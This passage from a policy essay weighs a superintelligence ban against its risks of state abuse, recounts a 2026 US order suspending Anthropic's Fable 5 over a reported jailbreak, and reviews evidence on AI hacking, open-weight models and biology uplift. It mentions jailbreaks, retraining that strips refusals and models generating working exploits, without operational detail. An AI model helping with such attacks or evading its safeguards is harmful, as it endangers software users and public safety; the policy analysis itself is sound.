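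A government could also forbid companies to build superintelligence and then build one in a military laboratory. Ministers might say they needed to study the threat, or that a rival country was cheating. Even an honest government could end up holding forbidden systems. Under ControlAI's draft of the British bill, a court that convicts a developer must order the model's weights, code and hardware forfeited to the government. Officials could then keep a copy of the forbidden system for as long as investigators needed it.

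A ban could help the leading companies by protecting them from new competitors. MIRI's treaty would let existing models stay in use but limit the computation used to train new ones. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 38 times that limit, so a newcomer could not use the same methods to produce a rival to the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already sell. Those companies would lose the chance to build something far more powerful, but their lead might last as long as the ban.

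Licences can protect large companies too, because complying costs a small company as much as a large one. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of that revenue, while a start-up might spend everything it had raised. Licences also let the leading companies keep improving their models, which a ban would not. Those companies do not act as if they expect to gain from a ban. Amodei opposes even a pause, and OpenAI prefers limits that companies agree among themselves.

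Countries without a vote on the treaty are most at risk of exclusion. The treaty's Executive Council would initially have two members, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues want as many countries as possible to join, but they would let only a few change the terms, so that the agreement could adapt quickly. Countries that stayed outside would face export controls on chips, and possibly sanctions and visa bans. Miotti, in Persuasion, also proposes export controls and sanctions against outsiders who try to build superintelligence. India or Brazil might therefore have to obey limits that the United States and China had set and could change without them.

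The danger for these countries would be greatest when the ban ended. The United States and China might decide that superintelligence had become safe, build it and continue to stop everyone else. Unlike the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which denied most countries nuclear weapons, a monopoly on superintelligence could let its two owners decide how far other countries' medicine, industry and defence advanced.

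The same thing could happen without a ban, if the first country to build a superintelligence used it to stop others from building their own. Some people support a ban for this reason. They point out that everyone would share the risk of an American or Chinese superintelligence, while those two countries would keep most of the benefits. While a ban holds, neither country has a superintelligence to withhold from others. The objection therefore applies most strongly to letting two governments alone decide when to lift the ban. Scher and colleagues suggest that the conditions for lifting it could include a globally monitored development project and progress on preventing concentrated power, but they leave the details open.

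Smaller countries already depend on decisions made in Washington. On 19 November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it feared some would end up in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for qualifying companies with American headquarters. A qualifying American company can therefore equip a data centre in Kuala Lumpur more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. The rule also covers the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved organisations, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A ban on superintelligence would rely on the same control over the supply of chips, though the department did not write this rule for that purpose.

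### Whether the powers would be new

Yudkowsky and Soares answer this objection in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It*. They argue that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that forbidding one more research programme would barely change the power of the state. They add that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. Their proposed treaties would forbid governments as well as companies to build superintelligence. They also argue that delay would make enforcement more intrusive, because in ten years a laptop might be enough for meaningful AI development.

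Scher and colleagues make a similar comparison, pointing out that the US government already inspects nuclear facilities, restricts the publication of nuclear research, controls exports of sensitive technology and conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans. These examples show that a ban would not require a wholly new kind of state, but not that such powers are harmless. Many critics would regard the surveillance of Americans as a warning. Far more people work with computers than with uranium, so a government that monitored computing would also have more opportunities for abuse.

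How governments use their existing powers is therefore important evidence. In June 2026, the US government used one of these powers to shut off the best AI model on the market.

### The Fable 5 order

Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with more safeguards, to the general public when it received a letter from the Commerce Department on 12 June. The letter required the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

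The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of tricking a model past its safeguards. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, an Amazon researcher had reported one, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to the administration. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak could make Fable work as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports Sacks's account but calls the facts murky.

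Anthropic disputed that the danger was serious. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the demonstration had revealed only a few minor software flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

On 26 June the department let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department could restore the controls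 if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

The episode supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that governments already have great power over AI. The US government got its way within hours, without needing a new law. A government that wanted to stop a truly dangerous model would need to act that quickly.

But the government faced few checks on how it used this power. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. The department had used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence.

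The order may also have exceeded the department's authority. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, centers on whether someone who types a question and gets an answer has received the technology itself. The user never sees the model's weights or code, and the bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter cited a regulation about military intelligence in particular countries, including Russia and China, but restricted people from everywhere. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June. Rozenshtein considered the legal basis plausible but wanted Congress to set proper standards.

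Some critics also suspected favouritism. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The R Street Institute, a think tank, objected that the government had singled out a company it disliked and imposed no similar controls on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although the same jailbreak worked on it. The government may have sincerely believed that Fable was more dangerous, but without published criteria, outsiders had no good way to tell whether it was acting on safety grounds or punishing Anthropic.

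The order still influenced companies after the department lifted it. The R Street Institute notes that President Trump's executive order on AI, signed that June, had made government reviews of new models voluntary and ruled out compulsory licences. But Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said Europe needed AI of its own.

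The settlement also strengthened ties between the government and the largest companies. Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release. It also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common score for the severity of jailbreaks, Bove reports. A common score would be useful, and the companies hope it will become the basis for industry-wide rules. But smaller developers would then have to meet standards that their largest competitors had helped write.

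This was a restriction on access, not a ban. For four days the government let selected American institutions use a powerful hacking model that it denied to everyone else. Under an effective ban on superintelligence, officials could not hand out access because there would be no superintelligence to use. They could still favour some companies when they approved training runs or allocated chips. The order also left Anthropic free to build stronger models, and the company finished training three more by October. Miotti argues in Persuasion that export controls fall far short because the greatest threat comes from what companies are trying to build.

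### Whether the present course is worse

Scher and colleagues accept that people could misuse their treaty for authoritarian ends, but they think the present course is much more dangerous. They expect a private company, perhaps in partnership with government agencies, to build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the system obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control it, and the advantage it gave them could make their rule permanent. A ban would prevent this and give societies time to create institutions that could govern such a system.

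This reply is in tension with the main case for a ban. MIRI's researchers want to stop superintelligence because nobody knows how to make it obey. If nobody learns in time, its builders will lose control of it and will not rule anyone. So the risk that someone uses superintelligence to become a dictator exists only to the extent that people can control it.

Suppose superintelligence has an 80 percent chance of arriving within twenty years if nobody bans it, and a small group that controlled it would have a 50 percent chance of establishing a lasting tyranny. If the chance that anyone could control the system is 5 percent, the risk of such a tyranny is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 2 percent. If the chance of control is 50 percent, the risk is 20 percent. Now suppose that enforcing a perfectly effective ban would carry a 3 percent risk of tyranny. The ban would raise the risk from 2 to 3 percent in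 the first case and lower it from 20 to 3 percent in the second.

These numbers are invented, but they show that the people most pessimistic about control should give the least weight to the comparison with one to ten rulers. They could still support the ban, because in the first case there is a 0.8 × 0.95, or 76 percent, chance of a superintelligence that nobody controls. They would then be supporting it to prevent extinction, while accepting some extra risk of tyranny.

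The argument still holds if its supporters state it conditionally, as Scher and colleagues do when they write about what would happen "if" someone developed an aligned superintelligence. A ban would prevent both a superintelligence that obeys a few owners and one that obeys nobody, so people who are unsure which to expect have a reason to support it.

Even then, the conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence is reasonably close, since otherwise people would live under the restrictions for decades and gain little. The second is that superintelligence, if it can be controlled, is likely to end up with very few owners. Someone who expects several companies to hold comparable systems, and courts to be able to restrain them, will put the risk of tyranny on the present course well below 50 percent.

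A tyranny that grew out of enforcing a ban would probably be easier to end than one backed by superintelligence, because a government that abused chip inspections would still depend on officials and soldiers who could refuse its orders. The difference would be smaller if the systems that remained legal were good enough for an AI-enabled coup. A ban that left such systems in use would need strong limits on the government that enforced it.

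### Limits on the enforcers

Scher and colleagues suggest multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and transparency as safeguards. Each makes enforcement slower or less complete, so the designers of a ban have to decide how much effectiveness to give up.

Section 11 of ControlAI's draft applies its ban on superintelligence to the Crown, which in British law means the government itself. Section 16 does the same for the rules on computing power, dangerous skills and automated AI research. An army laboratory would therefore face the same restrictions as a company. This would have a military drawback, because the intelligence services apparently could not train a model to become much better at breaking into enemy networks, even to learn how to defend against such a model. Countries without such a law could gain an advantage.

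A state would also find it hard to enforce the rule against itself. A fine on a ministry would only move public money from one account to another, and the prosecutors would work for the state they were prosecuting. Foreign inspectors would be a stronger check. MIRI's treaty supports independent verification by the United States and China, and Chinese inspectors would have no reason to overlook an American military project.

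**Narrow scope.** The British draft lets officials use information about computing only to carry out the act or to investigate and prosecute offences under it. A minister could not lawfully use the records to find the source of the newspaper's leaked documents. The minister would also have to show Parliament why the required precautions went no further than necessary to meet the threat. But officials could not use evidence of a large fraud that they found in the records. More seriously, a narrow ban could miss a new way of building AI that needed far fewer chips. The draft therefore lets the minister, with Parliament's approval, add new skills and research goals to the restricted lists, but this power makes the scope less certain.

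**Expiry dates.** A legislature could let the enforcement powers lapse after, for example, five years unless it voted to renew them. Officials would then have to defend their record regularly. But legislators may renew such powers out of habit. Section 215 of the USA Patriot Act, which gave the US government access to business records, was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress repeatedly extended it until it lapsed in March 2020. An expiry date could also encourage companies to buy chips and wait for the powers to lapse. If only the surveillance powers expired, the ban would stay in place, but officials would find it harder to catch violators.

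**A wider council.** Giving more countries a vote would make the treaty fairer but could make it too slow to keep up with better training methods. Suppose each member has an independent 90 percent chance of agreeing to a necessary change. Two members would both agree 81 percent of the time, while ten would all agree only 35 percent of the time. If seven votes out of ten were enough, the change would pass about 99 percent of the time. But the other members could then outvote the United States or China, and either might leave the treaty.

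The council could let a small group tighten the limits quickly but require the consent of many more countries to lift the ban. This would make it harder for two powers to build superintelligence and exclude everyone else. But it could also let a few governments delay a system that had become safe and could save many lives.

**Independent review.** In an essay published days before the order on Fable, Amodei supported a government power to block dangerous models but wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" (quoted by Rozenshtein). A court could provide some of that protection, but if judges had to approve every order in advance, a dangerous model might remain available for weeks while they considered the evidence.

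A faster method would let an order take effect immediately but end after fourteen days unless a court confirmed it. For Fable, that deadline would have been 26 June, the day the department began to relax its controls. The government would have had to show judges its evidence about the jailbreak and explain why using a model counted as an export. Judges could still misunderstand a technical dispute or defer too readily to claims about national security. They could also wrongly let a developer continue with a system that later escaped control, and an appeal would then come too late.

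## Does spreading capability help attackers or defenders more?

The powers needed to enforce a ban are easier to justify if widely available AI would let small groups kill millions of people than if it would mostly help people protect themselves. Which is more likely depends on the offence–defence balance, meaning whether a technology makes attack or defence easier, and by how much. This balance can differ from one danger to another, so the same AI model could make banks safer from hackers and a deliberate pandemic more likely.

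### Software flaws and pandemics

A hacker needs only one usable flaw in a program, while its maker has to worry about all of them. But the maker can read the program's code and, after finding a flaw, send the same fix to every customer.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The attackers' AI finds each one with probability *p*, and the defenders' AI independently finds and fixes each one with the same probability. On average, attackers then know of 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) unfixed flaws. That is 9 flaws if *p* is 0.1, 25 if it is 0.5, 9 if it is 0.9 and about 1 if it is 0.99. Improving both sides' AI equally therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern that Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019).

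Even in the last case, there is about a 63 percent chance that attackers know of at least one open flaw. Finding a flaw also does not fix it. If both sides find 90 percent of the flaws but customers install fixes for only half of all flaws, attackers have 45 flaws to use. In March 2017, Microsoft issued a fix for a Windows flaw. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to hit more than 200,000 computers whose owners had not installed the fix, and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts.

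Nobody can send eight billion people protection against a virus the way a company sends out a software update. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine that December. By then, the official death toll was about 1.5 million. Even a much faster response might be too slow, because if cases doubled every five days, one case would become about a million in 100 days.

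A biological attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skills that a hacker does not, and suppliers can refuse to serve him. Successful attacks may therefore stay rare, but a single one could do far more harm than most cyberattacks and would be much harder to undo.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In the paper that introduced the vulnerable world hypothesis, Bostrom compares inventing things to pulling balls out of an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided pulling out a black ball by luck, and they cannot put a ball back once it is out.

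He hypothesises that, if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless they change how the world is governed. At present, states cannot reliably stop every small group from breaking the law, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

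A technology can meet this description even if it isn't very easy to use. Bostrom imagines a world where a team of five semi-skilled people could build one crude nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, he expects that civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

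Limiting access to a dangerous technology helps a great deal only if it excludes nearly everyone. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. Suppose 8,000 people try, and the technology lets each of them kill somewhere between a million people and everyone, with every tenfold step equally likely. Even at the bottom of that range, they could together kill far more than 1.2 billion people, or 15 percent of humanity, and so could half as many attackers. Eight attackers would each have to kill 150 million people to reach 1.2 billion, and the chance that the technology is that destructive is about 44 percent. A few closed developers might manage to exclude nearly everyone, but the developer of a popular open-weight model cannot.

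Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. His most general remedy is a frightening one, a state in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. He estimates that this would cost less than 1 percent of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. He also recommends slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first.

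### When obedient AI is still dangerous

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the scientist Michael Nielsen applies Bostrom's idea to superintelligence. He argues that people have focused too much on whether such a system would escape control, when the underlying danger is the power it would give to whoever used it, whether a person or the system itself. An obedient system could do enormous damage in the hands of a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the doomsday cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Aum had more than 10,000 members, including trained scientists, but most of its chemical and biological attacks had limited success. Nielsen fears that superintelligence would give such groups the competence they usually lack.

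A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen thinks this protection would weaken as more organisations built superintelligence. Armies and some open-source groups will want systems without restrictions. Developers have a clear goal when they train a model to understand the world, but before they can teach it what to refuse, people have to agree on which knowledge is too dangerous, and knowledge that helps scientists cure diseases can also help someone cause them. Retraining can also weaken a model's refusals cheaply. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who spent only a few hundred dollars to make an open-weight model much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent.

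Nielsen goes further and argues that work on alignment can increase the danger. Developers trained ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers, which made it more polite and helped it become hugely popular. Its success drew more money and talent into the race for superintelligence. He accepts that people may well need to keep control of AI but does not think control alone would make them safe.

Nielsen's (2024) argument in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* depends on the existence of "recipes for ruin", his term for cheap and simple ways for a small group to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows of one today. He explains that whether something is a recipe for ruin depends partly on its surroundings. A pathogen that would devastate one population may do little to another that already has immunity. Spreading defences in advance can therefore turn a catastrophe into a manageable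 problem. But he also considers recipes that are extremely hard to defend against in any circumstances. The only protection against those might be to stop the research that leads to them.

People who favour distribution can answer that societies have usually fixed the problems caused by new technologies as those problems appeared. Nielsen agrees that this has worked thousands of times and expects it to keep working in the short term, but he doubts that institutions could keep up if AI produced discoveries much faster.

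He prefers work that builds better government and stronger defences outside the AI companies. He does not conclude that a few companies should keep the technology to themselves. He expects rivals to build superintelligence too unless one organisation gains totalitarian dominance, which he does not want either. He admits he cannot see a complete path to safety.

### Compared with what people can already do

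Bostrom and Nielsen are mostly concerned with technologies that do not exist yet. For existing models, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) recommends that researchers measure marginal risk, which is the risk an open model adds compared with existing technology, such as a search engine, or with a closed model. An answer that looks alarming adds little risk if it only copies a public encyclopaedia.

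Kapoor and colleagues propose a six-step method for assessing whether open models add to the risk of misuse. Researchers identify the threat and the likely attackers, describe the existing risk, and list the existing defences. They then look for evidence that open models add to the risk, consider how easily defenders could respond, and state their assumptions. The team applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They stress that an incomplete study may still be right, but it cannot show by itself that open models increase the danger.

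Using this method in 2024, Kapoor and colleagues reached opposite conclusions about two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk low for AI that searches for software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the same AI, and they knew of no proven case in which criminals had used open models to find flaws. They found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people. Open models had made these much easier for amateurs to produce, and good defences seemed hard to find.

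The estimated risk from releasing a model's weights depends on what the release is compared with. Suppose the yearly chance of some attack is 1 percent when attackers have only a search engine, 1.3 percent with a closed model and 1.5 percent with an open one. The open model adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk with a search engine, but only 0.2 points to the risk with a closed model. A regulator deciding whether to allow the release should use the smaller number if the closed model will be on sale anyway. Closed models are not always safer. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, xAI's hosted chatbot, had produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days.

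Small increases can also add up. If each new model raises the risk by 10 percent over the previous one, every release may look acceptable, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times the original. A regulator who wants to limit total risk therefore needs to compare each new model with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous model.

Kapoor and colleagues say their method cannot be used to predict unknown dangers or to weigh the benefits of openness against the risks. They also leave out AI takeover. Their judgement about software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not greatly change the offence–defence balance. Both assumptions need checking against 2026's models.

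### How far open models are behind

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. The gap on its capabilities index is 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025, when it was three months and 7 points.

An average can hide large differences between skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test in which models look at photographs of half-assembled furniture and reason about how it fits together. Open models are about seven months behind on that test.

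In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It compared the hacking ability of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with that of earlier closed models. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that normally take ten years of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

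AISI also tested the models on simulated computer networks. One exercise had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it used only a few networks, and none had defenders fighting back.

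Overall, AISI put the two models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models in most of 2025. The gap in hacking has narrowed, while the gap in general capability measured by Epoch AI has widened slightly. Both findings can be right because they cover different skills and different groups of models.

Open models are also cheaper to use. At advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For $1,000, a user could make about 12 attempts with Claude Opus 4.5 and 840 with V4-Pro. A volunteer checking free software would benefit from the lower price as much as a criminal would, but the criminal may need only one of those attempts to succeed.

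These results do not show that open models will match the latest closed ones within seven months. GLM-5.2's skills resembled those of models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest advances in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI and its American counterpart later tested a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, on flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The Decoder reports that it did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

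### A laboratory trial with novices

Written tests suggest that AI has become very good at biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models outperform experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory procedures and working out why an experiment failed. But a beginner who receives excellent advice may still be unable to carry it out.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work that involves some of the skills needed to misuse biology. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI and the internet or the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core task (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

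The result is reassuring about that summer's models, but it does not prove that they gave no help. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a trial of this size would have had only about a 28 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five parts of the work. When the researchers combined the parts, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

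The trial ran from June to August 2025, so it cannot show what a novice could do with a model from late 2026. Current models may give better instructions, identify mistakes from photographs or guide a user through many more steps. They may also make little difference if the main obstacle is manual skill. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, and better scores on written tests cannot replace one. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who may need help with different problems.

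### Attack and defence in 2026

The best public evidence on defence comes from web browsers. In March 2026, Anthropic and Mozilla reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 security flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them highly serious. When Anthropic asked the model to turn flaws into working attacks, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, which suggested that AI was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

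That advantage for defenders did not last long. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working attacks. The 2024 judgement that open models added little risk had assumed no such dramatic change. But Mozilla used the same model to find and fix 271 flaws for a single Firefox update, and argued that defenders could eventually win because a program contains a limited number of flaws. If Mozilla is right, Firefox is near the favourable end of the earlier calculation, where both sides can find almost every flaw.

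Firefox has a professional security team and updates itself on most users' machines, but many other programs have neither. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it said that more than 99 percent of the flaws the model had found had no fix yet. AI had sped up the search for flaws, but people still had to check the reports, write fixes that broke nothing else and persuade users to install them.

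Criminals used AI in 2026 too. Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking attacker with limited skills used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries in January and February. The attacker relied mainly on weak passwords and moved on to easier targets when a network was well defended. The security company Gambit said a hacker had used Claude to steal about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies.

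Amazon's case shows that AI can let an unskilled person attack on a large scale, but also that ordinary precautions still work. Neither case required open weights, but the public record may understate misuse of open models. Companies can see misuse of their own services, while a criminal who runs an open model at home may leave no trace. Safeguards on closed models can also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found in July.

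### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments cannot keep a particular dangerous capability scarce for long. Her reason is the same falling costs that would weaken a fixed compute limit. She compares the problem to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

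Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. She wants society to use it to prepare, and does not conclude that people should release everything. Governments could help hospitals and power companies improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and invest in vaccines that work against many viruses. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe the general aim as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread.

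Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous hacking skill today. Open models with the same skill arrive after four months, but defenders need nine months to prepare, so society is exposed for five months. In general, the exposure is

delay before defenders start + time they need − time until open copies arrive,

or zero if the result is negative. The table shows how different policies would change the example.

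| What changes | Attackers get the skill after | Defenders are ready after | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 months | 9 months | 5 months |
| Developers release open copies three months later | 7 months | 9 months | 2 months |
| Defenders finish three months faster | 4 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| Both of these | 7 months | 6 months | None |
| Defenders start two months late | 4 months | 11 months | 7 months |
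| A ban stops open copies for a year | 12 months | 9 months | None |
| A secret project breaks a ban and attackers obtain the skill first | 0 months | 9 months | 9 months |

Delaying release and speeding up defence have the same effect in this example, but they would pose different difficulties for governments. The two open models in AISI's July comparison are Chinese, so an American or British law could not delay their successors without China's cooperation. Faster patching works whoever releases the model, and it also protects people from criminals who use closed models. But a delay does not help if defenders do not know about the capability or cannot access it. Toner therefore also wants developers to forecast dangerous skills and test for them early.

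Defenders become ready at different times. If the share of vulnerable computers halves every two months, 25 percent are still vulnerable after four months and about 9 percent after seven. That three-month delay would therefore leave attackers with almost two-thirds fewer targets when they first get the open model.

A ban could close the gap completely if it stopped the capability from appearing anywhere. If the capability already exists in a closed model, a ban would only delay the threat, and defenders would have to use the delay to prepare. A ban that failed could leave them worse off than in the original example, because they would have had neither a warning nor the best tools for preparing. Governments could reduce that danger by continuing to improve software, ventilation and vaccines during the ban.

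The same calculation gives a different answer for biology. If hospitals, vaccine makers and building owners needed three years to prepare, a four-month lag would leave people exposed for 32 months. Another three months of delay would reduce that only to 29. A short delay before release therefore helps mainly against dangers that defenders can deal with quickly. Against the others, governments would need much longer limits on access, or controls on the physical materials an attacker needs.

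New capabilities may also arrive before defenders have dealt with the old ones. If a dangerous skill appeared every six months and each took nine months to defend against, defenders would be working on one and a half problems at a time on average. Toner admits that her approach might fail if AI advanced very fast or several threats arrived together. She also limits it to misuse and is much less hopeful that people could adapt to AI systems that escaped control. Her objection to permanent limits on a fixed capability therefore does not refute the case for limiting the frontier, where a developer still needs a very large, visible collection of chips.

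### Findings that would change the policy

A larger laboratory trial with 2026 models would be especially informative. If novices with AI still did no better than those without it, the biological weapons case for restricting these models would be weaker. If their success rate rose from 6 percent to 30 percent, governments would have a strong reason to keep comparable models closed until they had better controls on materials and defences against disease. Researchers should repeat the trial as models improve, before developers publish the weights.

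For hacking, the time it takes to install fixes matters more than the number of flaws AI finds. Wider release would look safer if most hospitals, power companies and small software projects could fix serious flaws within the four to seven months before open models catch up. It would look more dangerous if open models matched Mythos Preview's attacking skill before most of the flaws it had found were fixed. Evidence that criminals routinely get past the safeguards on closed models would also favour release, since keeping models closed would then protect people less and still deny defenders a useful tool.

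Developers might also be able to publish a model without its most dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data of small models. The models kept most of their other abilities and resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on the missing material. But they could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt. If the method works on frontier models, a developer could give defenders open tools for finding software flaws without giving everyone expert help with biological weapons.

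## Does distribution make rivals and the public feel less threatened?

Supporters of distribution also expect that if nobody holds a decisive lead in AI, governments will have less reason to race or attack, and the public will worry less. This claim is partly about what people believe, so evidence about software flaws and pandemics cannot settle it. Governments' fears matter most because they can lead to war.

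### Why a harmless lead can provoke an attack

War wastes lives and money, so two governments that agree on the likely winner should both prefer a settlement that reflects those odds. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is that governments hide their real strength and bluff about it. Another is that a state that is growing stronger cannot make a binding promise not to exploit its strength later, which he calls the commitment problem. Its rival may then launch a preventive attack, fighting now because it expects to be much weaker later. Fearon blames such attacks on the commitment problem more than on the growth of power itself, because the rival could safely wait if the rising state could make such a promise.

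Suppose an American company is close to building a superintelligence, and the president sincerely promises to use it only for medicine and industry. China's leaders might believe him and still be afraid, because Americans will elect another president within four years and the system will still exist. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, lists what enthusiasts expect from such a system, including weapons that nobody can defend against, a shield against nuclear missiles, explosive economic growth and propaganda that can remake another country's politics. A government that believed half of this would think its survival depended on a foreign leader's goodwill.

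Suppose such a government values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, and war would subtract 20 points whoever wins. It has a 50 percent chance of winning now, so attacking is worth 50 − 20 = 30. If it waits, the leader's AI will reduce that chance to 10 percent. Waiting is worth about 10 even if no war follows, because the rival would have to bargain from those odds, so it prefers to attack.

If the leader shares enough AI to keep the rival's later chance at 35 percent, waiting is worth 35 and the rival does not attack. In this example, a preventive attack is worthwhile when a state expects its chances to fall by more than the losses from fighting. The expected fall is 40 points without sharing and 15 with it.

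The speed of the change matters too. Powell (2006) found that a large, rapid shift in power underlies preventive war and the other commitment problems Fearon described. The rising state can keep the peace during a slow shift by making large enough concessions along the way, but in a rapid one even giving up everything in dispute today may not make up for what the other side expects to lose. Recursive self-improvement could cause a large, rapid shift, so slowing it might reduce the risk of war as well as accidents. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, concludes that the commitment problem in particular creates a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence.

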